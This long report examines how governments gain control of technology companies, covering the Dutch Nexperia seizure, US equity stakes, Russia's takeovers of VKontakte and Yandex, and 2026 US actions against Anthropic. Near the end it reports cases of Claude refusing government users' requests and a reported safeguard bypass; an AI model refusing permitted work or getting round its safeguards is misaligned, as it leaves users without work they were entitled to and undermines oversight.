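A court took more control of the company than the minister had. At the request of Nexperia's own board members, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang in October, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has lost its majority of votes during the case. It also states that the minister's order played no role in the court's decision. The two actions were less separate politically. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American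 officials had warned the Dutch of further escalation unless Zhang left.

China could retaliate effectively because Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe and sends them to China for finishing, as DW explains. On October 4 the Chinese commerce ministry banned the export of finished parts. Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China began to grant exemptions after President Trump met President Xi Jinping on October 30, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order, which had lasted 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the move as a response to Chinese goodwill. Jacobs describes the suspension as returning control to the Chinese owner, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court upheld them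 and ordered an investigation.

More than a year after the order, the two halves of the company are still fighting. The Chinese subsidiaries stopped obeying headquarters in October 2025. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) of Nexperia's assets until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. On November 11, 2026, the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China and stop obstructing the business, with fines of up to €300 million. The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed may look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech describes a plan for outsiders to take a controlling stake in everything except the Chinese companies, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that and say they are not currently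 preparing to sell a majority stake or split the company. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports that Wingtech intends to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China.

Dutch law could be used to control the company's headquarters and voting rights, but not to make the people running a factory in Guangdong follow instructions. A government that seized a multinational cloud company might likewise lose control of its foreign data centers, though a data center usually depends more on its head office's software than a factory does.

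### Buying a share instead

The American government has recently gained influence over technology companies by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025 it acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants Congress had already approved for the company. It has since taken stakes in IBM and in several quantum computing and minerals firms. In May 2026 Trump said he should have asked for a larger share of Intel.

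Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and in June 2026 Trump said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public. On July 2 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. According to Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, and a single government vehicle would have held equal stakes in other leading developers, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* compares the plan to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests state wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend, and adds that the plan would probably need approval from Congress. Republic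 World's *OpenAI Reportedly Offers US Government A 5% Stake Worth $42 Billion* reports that the White House and all four companies declined to comment. The talks were still at an early stage, and no other developer had publicly agreed to join.

Accounts differ on whether this was an offer or a demand. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), sees a president taking a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly raised the idea himself in early 2025. Both could be true, because a company may offer a gift knowing what the recipient could do to it, and in June 2026 the government had just shown its power over AI companies by making Anthropic withdraw two models.

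One argument for public ownership, roughly Altman's, is that if AI produces enormous profits while reducing the value of ordinary work, a public stake would give citizens an income from it. Supporters of full ownership care more about control, and they see the atomic monopoly as an encouraging precedent. A civilian commission ran it, overseen by a joint committee of Congress, and Congress loosened it after eight years. Another argument is that the state needs models nobody can withdraw. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's weights no longer depends on the vendor's policies or finances. But the paper is discussing open-weight models, which a government can download. If those are good enough for the government's purposes, this argument weakens the case for taking over a developer.

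Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that broad taxes or general regulation could address the same concerns. Public shareholding also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that profits when a developer grows has a reason to be lenient about that developer's safety failures and strict with rivals in which the government holds no stake. The danger of entrenchment depends heavily on who manages the shares. A ruler gets little leverage over companies from an independent fund that pays dividends by formula, but a fund that answers to the president gives him a standing reason to summon their executives.

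A 5 percent stake gives its holder very few formal powers. It brings a share of any dividends, limited rights to inspect records and, if the shares carry votes, 5 percent of the votes. It gives no access to weights or chips and no right to direct managers. The founders of Meta and of Google's parent company hold special shares that outvote everyone else, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Under the terms Intel announced for the government's 10 percent stake, the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board in most matters. Special terms can matter far more than the size of a holding. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government took a single "golden share" that carries no ordinary ownership but lets the president veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters and other major decisions. A similar share in a cloud company could give the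 government more control over who gets that company's chips than a 10 percent stake on Intel's terms would.

Presidents can also pressure a company in which the government owns no shares. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan then went to the White House, the government got its shares, and Tan kept his job.

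## Russia's takeover of VKontakte and Yandex

The Kremlin gained control of Russia's largest social network, VKontakte, and got the foreign owners out of its largest search company, Yandex, without formally nationalizing either. Both companies changed hands through sales spread over many years, which company filings record in unusual detail. The Kremlin cared more about the companies' audiences than their computing power, but Yandex also had a data center in Finland with AI chips, which its Dutch parent company kept.

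### VKontakte

Pavel Durov co-founded VKontakte in 2006 and ran it while owning only 12 percent. Mail.ru Group, an internet company partly owned by the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, held 40 percent and let Durov vote its shares from May 2012, according to Wikipedia's *VK (service)*. Durov's co-founders owned the other 48 percent until April 2013, when they sold it to United Capital Partners (UCP), a Moscow investment fund. Durov and UCP soon fought over control of the company.

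The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, wanted VKontakte's help against protesters. In December 2011 Durov published an FSB request to close groups that were organizing protests over a parliamentary election. In April 2014 he published a second letter, saying that it had arrived on December 13, 2013, and that the FSB had demanded personal data on the organizers of Euromaidan, the protest movement then active in Ukraine. Global Voices' *So Long, Mr. Durov, and Thanks for All the Fish* (2014) reported that he also described pressure to close opposition politician Alexei Navalny's group.

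In December 2013, Durov sold his 12 percent stake to Ivan Tavrin, who ran MegaFon, a mobile operator that Usmanov controlled. The sale gave Usmanov and his allies about 52 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Durov Sells Vkontakte Stake to Usmanov Ally* (2014). On March 18, 2014, Mail.Ru Group announced in *Acquisition of Bullion Development Limited* (2014) that it would buy Tavrin's stake, adding that "no changes to the operational control over VK are intended". The purchase closed on April 4. By April 22, Durov had lost his job. He had submitted a resignation and withdrawn it on April 3, but the company maintained that the withdrawal was invalid, according to The Moscow Times' *Vkontakte Founder Pavel Durov Learns He's Been Fired Through Media* (2014). UCP said it had not approved his dismissal.

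The filings confirm the sales and their dates, but only Durov connects them to the FSB. Global Voices' *Censorship by Litigation in Russia?* (2014) points out that his explanation changed. In January 2014 he said he had sold his stake because he wanted to be free of possessions, but in April he said he had sold it so that nobody could use it to pressure him after he refused the FSB. Press descriptions of the letter he posted also differ. Tengrinews' *Russian FSB demanded Ukraine protest group details* describes a request about the people running 25 pages, while Silicon UK's *The Founder Of Russia's Largest Social Network Is Fired, Flees The Country* mentions a list of 39 users. Even if the letter is genuine, it proves only that the FSB wanted the data. The demand and the sale fell in the same month, which supports Durov's account, and he may not have felt free to speak in January. But Mail.ru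 had wanted control for years and UCP was at odds with him, so both had commercial reasons to want him gone.

Mail.ru bought UCP's 48 percent of VKontakte for $1.47 billion on September 16, 2014, and became the sole owner. Mail.Ru Group's *Acquisition of 48% of Vkontakte* (2014) states that Gazprombank, a bank linked to the state gas company Gazprom, lent Mail.ru 22.2 billion rubles (about $585 million) for the purchase. All sides dropped their lawsuits, and UCP gave up its claims to Telegram, the messenger Durov had started in 2013.

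None of the known prices shows a discount. According to Wikipedia, one co-founder's family sold its 40 percent stake for $1.12 billion in 2013, which values VKontakte at $2.8 billion. According to East-West Digital News' *Mail.ru Group paid $345 million for its 12% stake in VKontakte* (2014), Mail.ru paid Tavrin about $345 million for 12 percent, which implies a valuation of $2.9 billion. The final purchase implies $3.1 billion. The price Tavrin paid Durov is not public.

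State-linked owners took over Mail.ru, by then renamed VK, in December 2021 by buying the holding company MF Technologies. A shareholder chart from VK shows that MF Technologies had 57.3 percent of VK's votes but only 4.8 percent of its economic value. The chart lists the new owners of MF Technologies as the insurer Sogaz (45 percent), the media group Gazprom-Media (45 percent) and the state corporation Rostec (10 percent). Reuters' *Russia's VK internet group sold to company linked to Putin ally* (2021) describes Sogaz as state-run and part-owned by a longtime ally of President Vladimir Putin. Usmanov's company did not disclose what it received. Interfax's *Former VK chief Dobrodeev heads up USM Telecom* shows that the state-owned bank Sberbank had already held 36 percent of MF Technologies, so the state turned a large minority stake into full control.

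VK's chief executive left as the owners changed, and on December 13 the company replaced him with Vladimir Kirienko, whose father is Putin's top domestic policy adviser, according to Bloomberg's *Son of Putin Aide Named Head of Russia's Leading Social Network*. Gazprom's spokesman became chairman of the board the following May. A ruler who acquired the founders' special shares in Meta or Google's parent company could likewise control the company without buying the rest of its shares.

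### Yandex

Yandex had a Dutch parent company, Yandex N.V., whose owners included many foreign investors. In September 2009 it sold Sberbank a "golden share" for €1. According to Yandex (2009), the share let the bank veto the purchase of more than 25 percent of the company by one investor or group, but gave it no board seat or say in operations. The company presented the sale as preparation for a stock market listing. The government had already classified Yandex as a strategic asset, as The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Acquires Priority Share in Yandex* notes, so the share also reassured officials about who might buy the company.

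From January 2017, a Russian law made any news aggregator with more than a million daily users responsible for the accuracy of the stories it displayed, unless it took them word for word from media registered with the state. Yandex ran the country's leading aggregator, and the law made unregistered outlets too risky for it to carry.

In July 2019 a member of parliament proposed a bill to cap foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20 percent. Yandex had been discussing a new structure for more than a year before it announced one on November 18, and the bill's sponsor then withdrew it (Cordell, 2019). Shareholders approved the plan on December 20. Sberbank handed its golden share to a new Public Interest Foundation with a board of 11 Russian citizens, according to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*.

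The foundation's share carried much greater powers than the old one. The foundation could block any holding of 10 percent or more, veto the sale of the main business and nominate two of the 12 directors. Meduza's *So we aren't shaken* (2019) lists other matters that needed its approval, including transfers of important intellectual property and partnerships with foreign governments. The Moscow Times (2021) wrote that the foundation controlled such areas and that state organizations appointed most of the foundation's board. The company's own documents, however, describe vetoes, which let the foundation stop decisions but not make them.

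After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Yandex gave up its news business. On August 23, it agreed to transfer its news aggregator, its recommendation feed Zen and its main page to VK. Yandex (2022) announced that VK would control the main page's content. In exchange, Yandex received the food delivery service Delivery Club and no cash. The swap closed on September 12. bne IntelliNews' *Yandex exits the news aggregating business in Russia* explains that the news service was causing Yandex problems at home and abroad, so the company had its own reasons to give it up.

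On February 4, 2024, Yandex N.V. agreed to sell its entire Russian business for 475 billion rubles, about $5.2 billion. Senior managers would hold 35 percent of the buying fund, the investor Alexander Chachava 25 percent, a fund belonging to the oil company Lukoil 15 percent and two businessmen the rest, according to Yandex N.V.'s *Shareholder Circular* (2024). None of them was a state body. The foundation approved the sale and was to keep a golden share in the Russian company, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. This share would give the state a say in Yandex's future without state ownership.

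The sale closed in two stages, the second on July 15, 2024. Yandex N.V.'s *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* gives a valuation of about $5.4 billion and proceeds of $2.8 billion in cash plus 162.5 million of the company's own shares.

### Why Yandex sold at half price

Russian rules required Yandex N.V. to sell at a discount. A government commission had to approve any sale of a Russian business by an owner from an "unfriendly" country, meaning one that had imposed sanctions on Russia. The price could be no more than half the value set by an approved appraiser. Yandex N.V.'s price of 475 billion rubles implies an appraisal of about 950 billion if the discount was exactly half.

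The circular gives 918 billion rubles, or $10.2 billion, as the market value of the whole group, including the parts that were not for sale, though The Moscow Times (2024) calls that figure the "fair value". Yandex was worth nearly $30 billion in 2021, so the sellers lost more to the war and its consequences than to the compulsory discount.

The commission's guidelines also called for a "voluntary" contribution to the Russian budget and allowed it to lock the seller's money in a restricted Russian account. Yandex N.V. was able to take its cash in Chinese yuan outside Russia. The power to make such exceptions gave officials another way to reward a cooperative seller. The sale also needed Putin's consent, formally because the group owned a bank on a protected list. Russia later raised the contribution to at least 35 percent of the undiscounted value and required presidential approval for every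 sale above 50 billion rubles, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Russian Countermeasures*.

An owner might sell a business at half price because keeping it looked worse. In June 2023 the Danish brewer Carlsberg said it had signed a deal to sell its Russian subsidiary, and a month later a presidential decree put the subsidiary under state management. The French food company Danone lost control of its Russian subsidiary in the same way while looking for a buyer. Yandex N.V. described both cases to its shareholders.

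Suppose an owner thinks the state will seize the business without paying with probability *s*. If it doesn't, the owner can use only a fraction *u* of the business's value, because Russia limits the dividends foreign owners can receive. Selling at a discount *d* is then better whenever 1 − *d* is greater than (1 − *s*)*u*. With *d* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.7 for illustration, the owner should sell once the chance of seizure passes about 29 percent. A few well-publicized seizures could persuade many other owners to sell.

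Western governments and companies added to the pressure. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex N.V.'s shares on February 28, 2022. Banks, auditors and suppliers stopped working with the group even where sanctions allowed it, and sanctions on wealthy Russians left fewer possible buyers. The European Union also sanctioned Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, who resigned as chief executive in June 2022. Bloomberg's *Tech Billionaire Volozh's Wealth Jumps After Breakup With Russia* (2025) calls the outcome a "Kremlin-managed breakup". That fairly describes who set the terms, but the company might well have had to split even if the Kremlin had been indifferent.

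### What happened to users and content

State influence over both platforms began before the final transfers. In the first months of the war, while Yandex still had a Dutch parent company, its news service drew on a list of approved outlets and left out independent reporting on the fighting. The law on aggregators had already given the state much of the control it would have had as owner.

Russian courts also convicted VKontakte users for posts and shared images while the company was privately owned, and in 2018 Mail.ru itself called for an amnesty. It is hard to know how much would have been different if Durov had stayed, because Russian law also requires other internet companies to store data and give it to the security services. But a founder willing to refuse could at least have made the demands public, as Durov did.

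VK, the company Durov built, has since developed MAX, which the government chose as Russia's national messenger in 2025. In August that year the communications regulator restricted calls on WhatsApp and on Telegram, the messenger Durov kept, and since September 1 sellers have had to install MAX on every new phone and tablet. MAX is also on the list of services that the government tries to keep available during mobile internet shutdowns.

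### How a forced sale replaces nationalization

The takeovers followed a similar pattern, although some steps are much better documented than others.

| Step | VKontakte | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory threat | FSB demands from 2011 | Aggregator law, proposed ownership cap, wartime decrees |
| Pressure on the founder | Durov's account only | Mainly EU sanctions |
| Friendly buyer | Usmanov's ally, Mail.ru, then Sogaz and Gazprom-Media | VK for news, then managers and Russian investors |
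| Discounted price | None visible in 2013–14, undisclosed in 2021 | At least 50 percent |
| Use of the asset | Control of the network, later MAX | Control of news and the main page through VK |
| Time taken | 8 years 8 months from UCP's purchase | 14 years 10 months from the first golden share |

Officials demanded data, made the company liable for what it published and decided which sales could go ahead. Private buyers then supplied most of the money. None of these steps required a law transferring the company to the state. The power to seize foreign companies mattered in the Yandex case, but only as a threat.

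Both takeovers moved faster at the decisive moments than their total length suggests. Mail.ru went from owning 40 percent of VKontakte to owning all of it within ten months of Durov's sale to Tavrin. Yandex N.V. announced in November 2022 that it was looking for a new structure, and it had left Russia 20 months later. There is no proof that anyone planned the sequence from the beginning. The 2009 golden share may have been meant only to keep out unwanted buyers, but because the share already existed, the foundation could strengthen it ten years later.

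An observer watching for entrenchment would have struggled to decide when to object. The golden share gave Sberbank no say in operations, shareholders approved the 2019 plan, and the news service went to another Russian company in a swap that looked ordinary. The clearest warning was probably the 2019 foundation, because Yandex could no longer sell its main business without the approval of this body, which was created to satisfy the government.

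### What escaped

Yandex N.V. kept four businesses outside Russia and renamed itself Nebius Group in August 2024. The most important was an AI cloud company with a data center in Finland, which held 2,800 AI chips at the end of 2023 and had room for 15,000. The four businesses employed about 1,300 people, many of whom had left Russia since the invasion. The Russian business had accounted for about 95 percent of the group's assets and staff and more than 95 percent of its revenue.

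Yandex's owners had lost most of their company, but the part they kept, Nebius, grew quickly after the separation as the AI boom made it more valuable. Nasdaq resumed trading in its shares in October 2024, and in December Nebius raised $700 million from investors including Nvidia, according to the company. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent computing capacity from it for $17.4 billion.

The machines in Finland belonged to a Dutch company and were out of reach of the Russian police. Administrators in Moscow could have shut the site down remotely, but its engineers also lived abroad. The split from Russia was still part of a deal with the Kremlin, which could have refused to approve the sale and left the owners with frozen shares and little money to expand. The Kremlin may have agreed easily in early 2024, when 2,800 chips in Finland looked minor beside Russia's leading search engine.

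Holding compute abroad protected the owners' property but did little to preserve independent compute inside Russia. The sale agreement bars Nebius from operating in Russia and Belarus and, for five years, from competing with Yandex's main businesses anywhere or hiring its staff. Nebius's licenses to technology developed by the Russian business expired during 2024. Russian journalists in exile could rent its chips, but a newspaper in Moscow would have to find another supplier.

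It also made the owners depend on other governments. Yandex N.V. spent months discussing the sale with American, Dutch and European Union authorities, and the company could not have rebuilt itself if those authorities had treated it as Russian. An American company using the same strategy today would need to be allowed to build abroad, which President Trump threatened to discourage in November 2026.

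### Differences from AI companies

Durov could leave Russia with Telegram, but he could not take VKontakte's users, who were mostly in Russia and nearby countries, and a social network is worth little without its users. An AI company can escape more easily if it prepares early, because it can copy its model weights before it leaves and serve customers anywhere from a data center in another country. However, most American AI companies have far more of their chips in the United States than abroad, just as Yandex had far more of its business in Russia.

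The compulsory discount also depended on foreign ownership. American founders and funds own most of the large American AI companies, so a president could not justify a low price by saying the owners came from an unfriendly country. To lower the price, he would have to damage the company first, and the owners could challenge that in courts that are more independent than Russia's.

Finding a friendly buyer would be harder too. Gazprombank's $585 million loan covered well over a third of Mail.ru's last payment for VKontakte. At half of its March 2026 valuation, OpenAI would cost $426 billion, more than almost any group of loyal investors could raise. It would be cheaper to acquire the votes and leave the other shares with their owners, as in the 2021 purchase of VK, and cheaper still to take a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel.

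The speed of a takeover might matter most. Yandex N.V. completed its exit from Russia about 29 months after the invasion. If world AI capacity doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows roughly seventeenfold in that time. If a ruler took that long to acquire a company that had stopped expanding, the company's share of the world's compute would fall to about a seventeenth of what it was at the start.

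## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, without buying shares or seizing chips. Each time it acted within days, whereas Russia's government took years to move VKontakte and Yandex to friendly owners. In February and March the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of Claude. In June an export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all their users. The public record of the first episode is much fuller because Anthropic sued.

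### Two limits on military use

Most of what is known about the first dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's August 27 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

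In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

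Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to stay within existing law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

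The Pentagon held that the government decides which lawful operations to carry out and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, commanders had good reason to worry. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he did not object to that use.

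Both disputed uses matter for entrenchment. Mass surveillance would help a ruler find opponents, and autonomous weapons would make the ruler less dependent on soldiers who might refuse an order. Nothing in Lin's order shows that the Pentagon planned either use.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put government orders first.

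Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because one treated the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. The Pentagon never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, so no court has decided whether the act would have allowed it. According to the record, Claude Gov's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon could therefore have argued that it was ordering an existing product on different terms, not a new one. Anthropic could have replied that training had also shaped which requests the model would carry out.

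On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company.

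Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal agencies. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The following day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done far more damage than the loss of federal customers. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's chips, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, his post required them to choose between the military and Anthropic. If both had dropped Anthropic, it would have lost most of its computing power without the government seizing a data center. In court the government conceded that no statute allowed such an order and did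 not defend it. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and in March the government's lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

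### Lin's ruling in California

Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers federal purchasing more widely. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged everything else, including the two social media posts, before Lin in San Francisco.

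Lin blocked the measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction. The administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Lin's final ruling in August went further than the injunction.

To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years, but the Pentagon recorded no supply chain concerns until the dispute became public. The government imposed the penalties a day after Amodei's statement.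 Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to sign had caused the designation, regardless of what the company told the press. Lin pointed out that this contradicted the government's other argument, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model no matter what the contract permitted. If that were true, signing would not have removed the risk.

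She also ruled that Anthropic, as an American company, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalties, because the government had shown no urgency. A conversation might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon also tests and approves each new version before it replaces the old one. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

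Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found procedural failures. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical notices that did not discuss any.

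Anthropic lost on the argument closest to the 1952 steel seizure case. Relying on the ruling against Truman, it argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin decided that a few passing references to purchasing laws could not establish that. Anthropic won mainly because of its free speech and due process rights and limits in the statute, rather than the separation of powers that had protected the steel companies. A developer that gave in quietly, or refused without speaking publicly, might have had a weaker case.

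The judge's order does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, still thinks she went too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

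The appeals court had already sided with the government on April 8, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, partly because a company cannot recover such losses from the government. It weighed this harm against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court calling Anthropic's side of this balance a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

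On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority was Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to hostile acts. The majority disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does,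 not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Katsas then had to find a real risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he relied on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests and on the argument over the overseas operation. He concluded the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

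The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. According to Lin's order, the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This would be true of almost any AI developer. The majority also relied on Anthropic's willingness to enforce its limits through training, but any developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests shows a similar willingness.

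Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. In her view, the majority's reading leaves a contractor to choose between meeting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

| Issue | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
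| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Bad motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Free speech | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | The refusal of an essential contract term was the reason |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
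| Procedural failures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Effect | Voids the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's boycott, and bars most agencies from enforcing Trump's order | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work |

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the statutes differ. That explains the disagreement over motive, but not the differences on free speech and due process in the table, because the same Constitution applies in both courts. The courts may have disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered the social media posts and the government-wide ban together with the designation, and the posts contain the most openly political language. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which is easier to explain as the result of a dispute over contract terms.

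On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also objects that the majority excused the missing procedures on the ground that they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

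Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On November 18 the administration urged the court to deny the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not yet announced a decision.

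### The June export directive

On June 12, while those lawsuits were pending, the government issued an export directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A reported bypass of safeguards prompted the order. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it could not verify its users' nationality. The government gave partial approval on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30. New commitments followed, and some observers regard this kind of bargaining as an informal licensing regime.

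American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States. A chipmaker can comply by checking the buyer and the destination, but a company selling online access to a model would have to check the citizenship of everyone who logs in, perhaps including its own engineers.

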